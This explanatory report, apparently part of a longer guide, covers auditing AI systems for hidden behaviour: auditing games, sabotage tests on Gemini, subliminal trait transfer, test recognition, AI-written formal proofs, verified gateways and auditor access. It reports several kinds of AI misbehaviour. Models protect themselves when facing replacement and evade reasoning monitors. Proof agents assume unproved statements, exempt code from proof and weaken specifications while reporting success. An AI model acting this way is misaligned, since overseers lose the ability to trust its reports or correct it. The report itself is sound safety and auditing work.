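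One model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An investigator that only chatted with the model rarely discovered this, since the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the helper had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

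Tools that examine activations were less useful on average. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but on one model that opposed AI regulation they raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

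Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator still drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the investigator mistook for flattery. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The tool for making models more honest also caused some of them to confess to faults they did not have.

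A client could not use these percentages as detection rates in a real audit. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so false alarms could not be measured, and the investigator succeeded if any one of ten guesses was right. Stronger investigators would probably do better, but researchers had added each behaviour with a short burst of training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

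### Testing Gemini for sabotage

Auditors of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find, and when they see bad behaviour they have to work out what it means. In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a system for testing whether its Gemini models would commit sabotage when working as agents. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) placed the models in 17 simulated work situations that gave them some incentive to do so. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs.

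*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the models played a role too enthusiastically or pursued a task too single-mindedly. The researchers tested these explanations with a second agent that changed one detail of a situation at a time. In one example, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it, and it acted to protect itself in 6.2 per cent of runs. When the agent deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Making situations more realistic and removing encouragement to misbehave generally brought sabotage close to zero.

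The tests themselves had provoked most of the sabotage, which could be read as good news. A member of the team was more cautious in the discussion of the results, arguing that if a few words are enough to set off sabotage, the model has a fault, because nobody can keep all such words out of its work.

The team also set tasks in Google's real research code, without inserting any flaws. In one, a model reviewed changes that included an upgrade to a program for detecting scheming by AI systems. A model trying to avoid detection might have found an excuse to reject the upgrade, which an honest model would have had no reason to do. The researchers concluded that current Gemini models do not seem to pursue a consistent hidden aim. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly reports no confirmed sabotage by four leading models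 working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

### Harmless-looking data that passes on a trait

Searching the training data fails if the harmful data contains nothing suspicious. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that broadly misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

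The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the first model tends to produce, though a person reading the numbers would see nothing about owls in them. Training adjusts the copy's weights to make those numbers more likely. Because both models started with the same weights, this adjustment also makes the copy more like the first model in other ways.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can have the same effect. They had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences on other subjects, and used a second AI system to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training another copy of the model on the remaining paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

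Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In June, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, traits passed on only when the add-on was a suitable size, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

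In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed this. They tuned the training speed separately for each size of add-on, and found that models with the smallest add-on picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a model that preferred cats, a model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a model with all its weights trained. Models trained in full could also pick up the trait, but they needed far more data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found some effect after full training, in models that drew more cats after learning from lists of numbers. AI companies train on very large amounts of data, so they can't safely assume that the problem is limited to add-ons.

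Auditors now have at least one promising way to look for such traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that best explains a set of data. If the data consists of questions *x* and answers *y*, they look for the instruction *s* that minimises

average of −log p(y | x, s)

where *p* is the probability that the original model would give answer *y* to question *x* under instruction *s*. For numbers from a model that loved cats, an instruction to love cats should give the lowest value.

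Trying every possible instruction would take far too long, so the SALVE method first finds a string of numbers that works in place of an instruction, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also found traits in data that had failed to pass them on to another model, so an auditor could use it before training begins. The mathematical argument assumes that somebody introduced the trait with an instruction and did not filter the answers, so it is less clear how well the method would work on data from a model with a fault nobody intended.

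*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that no single check covers every case. When Madl excluded a company's name from what a model learned, the model still picked up a preference for that name through related words. An auditor could detect this afterwards by looking for words that had become unusually likely. But a habit of agreeing with false statements passed from one model to another at about 63 per cent of its original strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

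Preventing the transfer is also difficult. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) substantially reduced it by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour early in training, but Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties made the transfer stronger. The two groups used different penalties and schedules, so a laboratory should test a method on its own models before relying on it.

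The most dependable precaution is probably to record which model produced each batch of training data and to audit that model too, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. This won't help if the audit of the earlier model also misses the fault.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's software had to infer that it was being tested from the steering wheel and the speed, whereas a language model can often tell from the wording of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed increased signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

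The usual way to measure how often a model reasons about being tested is to have an AI system read its reasoning. OpenAI does this to look for what it calls metagaming, which is when the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in half of the runs of one important test. A falling count would not necessarily be reassuring, because a more capable model might recognise more tests but write about it less.

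Metagaming covers more than recognising tests. As OpenAI explains, a model may follow the rules because it thinks a monitor could catch it, without considering whether the situation is real. Such a model should also behave well in deployment, as long as it believes the monitor is working. A model that behaves well only during tests is much more dangerous, but a count of metagaming doesn't distinguish the two. After critics questioned its results, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

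The main response has been to make tests more realistic, as Google DeepMind did by using its own code. The UK AI Security Institute checks realism by showing a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asking which is the test. The models often answered correctly. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind researcher objected that this exaggerates the problem, because a model can pick out a test more easily when told that one of two transcripts is a test. Gemini usually acted more safely when it noticed a test, but it sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive.

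More realistic tests help most against a model that is willing to misbehave whenever it does not recognise a test. If such a model recognises half of 2,100 tests and misbehaves in 2 per cent of the others, auditors can expect about 21 transcripts that show misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues raise the possibility of a more careful model that commits sabotage only when it is certain the situation is real. Against that model, auditors would need tests that it could not distinguish from its ordinary work even when it looked for differences. Otherwise they would have to catch it after release, by checking the code it writes and the actions it takes.

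## Proving properties instead of searching for flaws

Readers and testers can miss a flaw, so a search that finds nothing always leaves some doubt. A mathematical proof can rule out a behaviour for every possible input, including triggers that nobody has thought of. But people can prove only some properties of some programs, and until recently the work was too expensive for almost all software.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

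Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as "never switches off the safety filter". The theorem applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose an auditor had a tool that could tell whether any given program ever switches off the safety filter. Someone could take a program that has nothing to do with the filter and add a final line that switches the filter off. The new program would switch off the filter only if the original one finishes, so the tool could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

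Auditing can still work, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. An auditor deals with one program at a time, and many programs are easy to settle. A tool can also be allowed to answer "don't know". For example, a laboratory could refuse to run any code unless its author supplies a proof that the code leaves the filter alone. The laboratory would turn away some harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove harmless, and their authors would have to write something simpler, but it would never have to decide the hard cases the theorem is about.

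### Readable programs that surprise their readers

Short, readable code can still behave in ways that experts do not expect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

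One of the programs is CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". In plain words, its code is:

```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's source code:
    search for a proof, at most k characters long,
        that the opponent will defect against me
    if the search finds one, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
```

When CUPOD plays a copy of itself, the natural guess is that both cooperate. To prove that its copy will defect, CUPOD seems to need a proof that the copy will find a proof that CUPOD will defect, and so on forever. No proof of limited length could contain such an endless chain, so both searches should fail.

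In fact, if *k* is large enough, both defect. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "CUPOD defects against its copy". The system can prove from the code that if P has a proof within *k* characters, CUPOD will find it and defect, which makes P true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, P then does have a proof within *k* characters when *k* is large enough, so both programs find it and defect. The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a proof, both programs will defect".

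The opposite program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. By the same reasoning, two copies with a large *k* cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two copies would do, after around five minutes of discussion in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that the programs would defect.

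Copies of CUPOD defect against each other while copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD looks like the more cooperative program. It cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates, whereas DUPOC defects by default. The outcome also depends on *k*, the limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion it defects. An auditor who found *k* in a settings file might easily mistake it for a performance option.

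*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the subject a more rigorous basis with about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics, mostly written by AI. It confirms that copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other and copies of CUPOD defect against each other. It also proves that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open question. It refutes the published answer to an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy". A few pairings remain undecided, including DUPOC against a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The outcome of that pairing depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

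Programs that reason about their own source code are unusual, and ordinary game-playing programs are easier to predict. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. However, CUPOD has no hidden lines or misleading names, and a reader who understands every word of it can still predict its behaviour wrongly.

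### A limit for trained models

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that no feasible amount of testing will detect. For some simple kinds of model, even an auditor with full access to the weights cannot efficiently detect such a backdoor.

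The result leaves open whether anyone could hide a backdoor from a full inspection of a large language model. It also does not imply that most backdoors are this well hidden, and a careless saboteur's may be easy to find. Other defences are not ruled out either. Auditors who supervise training may be able to stop someone from planting a backdoor, and a developer might be able to remove one by further training without finding it.

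### How formal verification works

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Take the earlier example of a program that decides whether a laboratory may release a model, based on the percentage of its answers that are dangerous. Part of the specification might be:

for every model *m*, if the program releases *m*, then score(*m*) ≤ 5

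Verifying the program takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, in which every term has an exact meaning.
2. A tool translates the program into the same language, using a definition of what each instruction does.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that every possible run of the program meets the specification. For a loop, this usually means finding a statement that is true at the start and stays true each time round, such as "no model on the release list so far has a score above 5".
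4. A proof checker goes through the proof and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

Testing could not give the same assurance as a proof, which covers every possible input at once. If a program's only input is a 64-bit number, trying every value at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, and the essential part of a checker can be small enough for experts to study closely. A proof from an untrusted AI system that passes the check is as reliable as one from a famous mathematician, provided that the checker, the definitions of the instructions and the specification are right. If the proof is about source code, the compiler must be right too, and a compiler can contain a backdoor of its own.

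### What seL4 cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose main job is to keep other programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) report that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and they proved that it never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the original proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code and ran to 200,000 lines. The whole project took about 25 person-years. That figure includes designing and writing the kernel, though it is often misleadingly quoted as the effort for the proof alone. In a talk, Heiser (2009) attributed 12 person-years to verifying the kernel and 10 to general tools and theory, and estimated that a team could repeat the verification in six. According to the blog microkerneldude, people wrote 165,000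 lines of the proof by hand and software generated the rest.

Even at six person-years per 7,500 lines, verifying a million lines would take 800 person-years. Reading them as slowly as the Pvote reviewers did would take 185. Verification would probably take more than 800, because Heiser (2026) describes the effort as growing with roughly the square of the specification's size. Dividing the software into modules reduces the effort, but less so when the modules depend heavily on one another.

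Verification found far more bugs than testing. Heiser's talk lists 16 bugs found by testing and 460 found by verification. Of those 460, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

### Proofs that AI systems write

AI has made proofs much easier to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. xv6 was not designed to be verified. It runs on several processor cores at once, so the proof has to cover every order in which the cores might act.

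| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| What the original proof covers | 7,500 lines of C | The finished binary |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Work | 12 person-years, plus 10 on tools and theory | Two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |

The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented computers. They gave the agents 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words. The proof is about the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

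Two people working for 102 days is less than seven person-months, about a tenth of Heiser's estimate for repeating the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different things, and because Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts who had to supply most of the important ideas. The agents were good at writing proofs but poor at choosing useful abstractions, and several times they spent days adding lemmas without making progress.

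Updating the proof is also quick. Any change to xv6's source alters the binary and breaks parts of the proof. The researchers moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. An agent typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes and never took more than about 12 hours.

Other projects support the same conclusion. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a widely used framework for verifying software in which many things happen at once. The agent proved all of them. Earlier automatic systems had proved between about 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material. However, people had already worked out what the Iris lemmas should state, which is a large part of the work.

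*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all written and verified by AI agents. Philipp estimates that this took a twentieth to a fortieth of the human effort that comparable manual work would take, based on a single comparison in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's time. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it has no run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory, not that it does its job correctly.

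The price depends partly on whether people pay for the AI by subscription or by use. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) says that pay-per-use proof agents are prohibitively expensive and that seL4 has about 70,000 separate proof goals. The agents that verified xv6 processed 174 billion input tokens, which would probably have cost far more than $3,000 without a subscription. Size is also a problem, since a million-line codebase is 150 times as large as xv6.

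### What people still have to read

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that AI has made it easier to produce candidate proofs but not, by itself, to trust them. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to confirm that the specification is the right one.

Philipp's project shows how a program can pass every proof and still be wrong. An agent wrote the part of a secure login program that derives encryption keys, and put two of the inputs in the wrong order. The checker accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order. The mistake showed up when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a standard program for secure logins. A saboteur would choose a gap in the specification that does not lead to such a visible failure.

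The main xv6 theorem also has gaps, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge. It limits what the screen may show. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. But a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. The proof also does not show that one program's data stays hidden from another, so a kernel that leaked passwords between programs could still satisfy the theorem.

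Writing a specification can expose a problem. The verification found 11 bugs in xv6, one of which broke none of the kernel's internal rules. If a program asked the kernel to stop process 0, which does not exist, the kernel marked an empty slot. The next program to take that slot then stopped immediately. The researchers noticed the bug because they had to describe what the command did, and the description was absurd.

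So far, AI systems are much better at writing proofs than at writing specifications. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test based on real programming problems, AI agents solved 85.0 per cent of the problems. Having them write their own specifications and verify their code did not help, but with a correct specification they solved between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent. *Specula* (2026) reports that when AI systems write formal models of existing software, the models often misrepresent it, for instance by including steps that the program never takes.

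Agents may also change what they are supposed to prove. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. An agent working on xv6 changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug it had not recognised. These agents may not have intended any harm, but an agent that did could do the same things.

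Auditors should therefore have the checker list every assumption that the final theorem depends on, and then read every definition in the theorem's statement. For xv6's main theorem, that means 4,627 lines, of which 1,591 describe what the screen may show and nearly all the rest describe the hardware. The theorem also depends on a published processor model of about 21,000 more lines. Reading the 4,627 lines at the Pvote pace would take about 1,540 hours, compared with 2,220 for the kernel. That is a modest saving for one small program, but auditors could reuse the hardware definitions for the next program.

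Auditors can also test a specification by trying to satisfy it with bad programs. The release specification above has an obvious loophole, since a program that never releases anything would pass. It has a more dangerous one if score(*m*) comes from the earlier scoring program that skips slow answers, because a prover would then accept a release program that lets through a dangerous model with a falsely low score. It helps if auditors list the harms that worry them before they see the specification, then look for the line that rules out each one.

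### Why nobody can specify a model's good conduct

The specifications so far cover things that a program handles directly, such as scores, files and characters on a screen. But good conduct by a large language model depends on things outside the program. Whether a model obeys the rule "Never help anyone plan a crime" depends on what the user intends and what happens afterwards. The same command to delete old logs may be routine maintenance on one system and sabotage on another.

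Developers can replace a vague goal with something measurable, but any proof then applies to the measure rather than the goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a recommendation system that should benefit its users. If the developers measure time spent on the platform instead of defining "benefit", posts that make people angry or addicted will score well. A proof that the system maximises time spent could be correct even if the system doesn't benefit its users.

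Another option is to have a second model judge which answers are harmful. The specification would then be exact: "the judge gives every answer a harm score below 0.1". But nobody can read the judge's weights either, so the auditors would have the same problem with the judge as with the model.

Even with an exact specification, someone would still have to prove that the model meets it. People usually prove things about ordinary code by following its structure, one function or loop at a time, where each part has a purpose they can state. A trained model repeats the same few operations with billions of different numbers, and its parts have no stated purposes. Researchers can prove modest facts about small networks, for example that tiny changes to a particular image do not change how the network labels it. Proving that a coding agent never sabotages its user's work would be much harder.

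### Designing software so that people can audit it

Developers can prove much more about the software around a model, especially if they design it for that purpose. Yee wrote Pvote, the voting program from the 2007 experiment, to be easy to check. An AI laboratory could do the same for the parts of its codebase that limit what a model can do.

This approach starts with a small trusted core, the part of the system that must be correct for a given guarantee to hold. Suppose a laboratory runs thousands of coding agents and routes all their actions through one program, the gateway. The gateway checks each request against a list of permissions, logs it and only then carries it out. If the gateway and its permission list come to 3,000 lines, reading them at the Pvote pace would take 1,000 hours, and a project the size of the xv6 proof could verify them. The core also includes the operating system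 and hardware beneath the gateway, which is a good reason to run the gateway on a verified kernel.

A typed language can rule out some mistakes automatically, because every value has a type and the compiler rejects code that mixes incompatible types. In the earlier example, a change made a function return 0.08 instead of 8 for 8 per cent, so the release program stopped blocking dangerous models. If percentages and fractions had different types, the compiler would have rejected the change. Most typed languages let programmers switch off some of these checks, but a simple search can list every place where they have.

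Everything outside the core should be isolated, so that the guarantees hold even if that code is malicious. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, an American research programme used seL4's isolation proofs on an autonomous helicopter to show that untrusted software could not interfere with the critical parts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also built a sandbox for xv6 and proved that any program running in it, verified or not, can change only files that the program that started it had already opened. The sandboxed program can still print anything, including a fake command prompt, so the proof does not cover what the screen shows until the machine restarts. An AI agent in a sandbox can likewise mislead the people who read its output.

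Finally, the laboratory needs to limit what AI authors may change. At first, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept each function's specification and proof in one file, and agents often weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Splitting them into separate files made it much clearer which files the agents should leave alone. Kan and colleagues enforced such rules with software that blocked any edit that added an unproved assumption, and rejected a proof if the agent had dropped or altered the statement to be proved. At the laboratory, agents could write code and proofs freely, but only people could approve changes to specifications, permission lists, the proof checker and the rules themselves.

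With a verified gateway, the laboratory could have guarantees like these:

| Guarantee | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|
| No agent can act on the laboratory's systems without leaving a record in the log | People ignoring the log or misunderstanding it |
| No agent can change the reward, evaluation or monitoring code directly | An agent proposing a harmful change that a person approves |
| No agent can contact a computer that is not on an approved list | An agent hiding information in messages to an approved one |
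| No model goes live unless two named people have signed the hash of its weights | Those two people relying on a misleading safety report |

These guarantees would hold whatever the agents' weights contained, including a backdoor that no test could detect, but they depend on the parts working together. According to a keynote abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. For example, a log writer might discard new entries when its disk is full, and a gateway might carry out each request after passing it to the log writer. Each would meet its own specification, but an agent that filled the disk could then act without leaving a record. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to specify and verify the gateway and the log writer as one system.

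## Who audits, with what access and what independence

Rebuilding programs, reading code, testing models and checking specifications require different skills, and few people have all of them. An AI company that hires auditors also has to decide how much to show them, and anyone who relies on the audit needs to know whether the auditors were free to report problems they found.

### A team for one audit

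A security engineer would probably notice a secret key stored in the wrong place, but might see nothing wrong with a scoring program that skips slow answers. A machine-learning engineer is more likely to ask which answers are slow. Managers sometimes approve a release before the tests have finished, and neither engineer could learn this from the code, so somebody also has to talk to the staff.

Here is a possible team for the laboratory in the earlier example, which wants to know whether anyone has made its model look safer in tests than it is (the figures are invented):

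| Expertise | Main tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Map the code, run the tools and read the 50,000 selected lines | 980 |
| Build systems | Rebuild the programs and check which versions, settings and weights are in use | 200 |
| Machine-learning engineering | Rerun the safety tests, train copies of the model and check the AI reviewer's findings | 400 |
| Interpretability | Examine the model's activations for signs that it recognises tests or holds back | 300 |
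| Statistics | Design the samples and calculate the detection and false alarm rates | 120 |
| Planting flaws | Hide flaws in a copy of the code without telling the other auditors where | 250 |
| The laboratory's own practices | Interview staff, compare their accounts with the records and write the report | 350 |
| Total | | 2,600 |

At $300 an hour, the work would cost $780,000. Computing and secure equipment might bring the total to about $1 million. Ten people could finish in about two months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar estimate, with very high uncertainty, of around $1 million or more for an audit that lasts several months and covers a company's practices as well as its models.

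Former employees know a laboratory's practices best, but they may still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring them for narrow technical tasks and choosing a lead auditor with no direct stake in the laboratory.

Few people are qualified to do these audits. In January 2026 the same paper estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time at specialist organisations evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20 staff. Many more firms test ordinary software security, so a team that audits a whole AI codebase will probably need people from both fields.

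### Levels of access

| What the auditors get | What they can do with it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |
| Weights | Study activations, search systematically for harmful inputs and train the model further | A scoring program that leaves out dangerous answers |
| Source code and training data | Read the explicit rules and trace a behaviour to its source | Production settings that differ from the code, and the reasons for a change |
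| Staff and internal records | Find out who asked for a change, who approved it and why | Anything that staff conceal or do not know |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries, which let them try only some of the possible inputs and don't let them test parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked a model that would have complied. This matters if somebody can switch the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

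Auditors who have the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would move the model towards a harmful answer, and apply them step by step. They can also alter the activations directly to push the model towards bad behaviour. If it still behaves well, that is stronger evidence than good answers to a list of prompts. Further training by auditors sometimes restores abilities that the developer tried to remove.

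Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. Testing the model with prompts can't rule this out. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which side the user was on, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. Auditors will rarely get this result, because a capable model's activations almost certainly encode what a user has just told it.

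The auditing games support the general argument, though not equally for every kind of access. In Anthropic's first game, the only team that failed was the one without the training data, and in the sandbagging game, further training worked better than reading transcripts. But in *AuditBench*, tools that examine activations helped less on average than better prompting. A company that will grant only one kind of extra access might help auditors most by sharing the training data.

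*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents queries as the minimum for any informative audit, because they test the actual system and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Auditors who have the weights still need to query the public product, which may run with different prompts and filters from the copy they received.

### Why developers limit access

A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical details. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially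 sensitive.

Google made a broader objection in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. But an auditor who wants to know whether the release program contains a hidden exception needs to read the program, although tests may well be a better way to measure performance.

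Companies can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Remote auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company can then run the tests on the real ones. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

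If auditors looking for sabotage work on the company's machines, an insider might see which files they open and remove a flaw before they reach it. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the auditors. For source code, the auditors could also take a complete copy on the first day and record its hash, so that nobody could alter the evidence unnoticed.

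### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on company procedures that a test of the finished model cannot reveal, such as monitoring every copy in use.

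METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already obtained more access than this. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning.

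On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the six people had company equipment and workspace. Their access to tools and systems was almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions.

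Those redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and described the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR weighed it.

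OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people, about a third of Apollo's January staff, for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting faults in how a task is scored).

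In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

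It is less clear how much source code these teams can read. Anthropic's risk assessors can presumably open at least some of its repositories, so METR's team probably can too. OpenAI's programme includes monitoring systems, which an assessor could hardly judge without learning how they work. But METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have described assignments that concern models, tests and the speed of research, and none that involves searching the codebase for planted flaws. Six people would need more than five months to read a million lines once, even at 200 lines an hour.

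### Legal powers and voluntary promises

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either to investigate risks on a European scale or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model by technical means "including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

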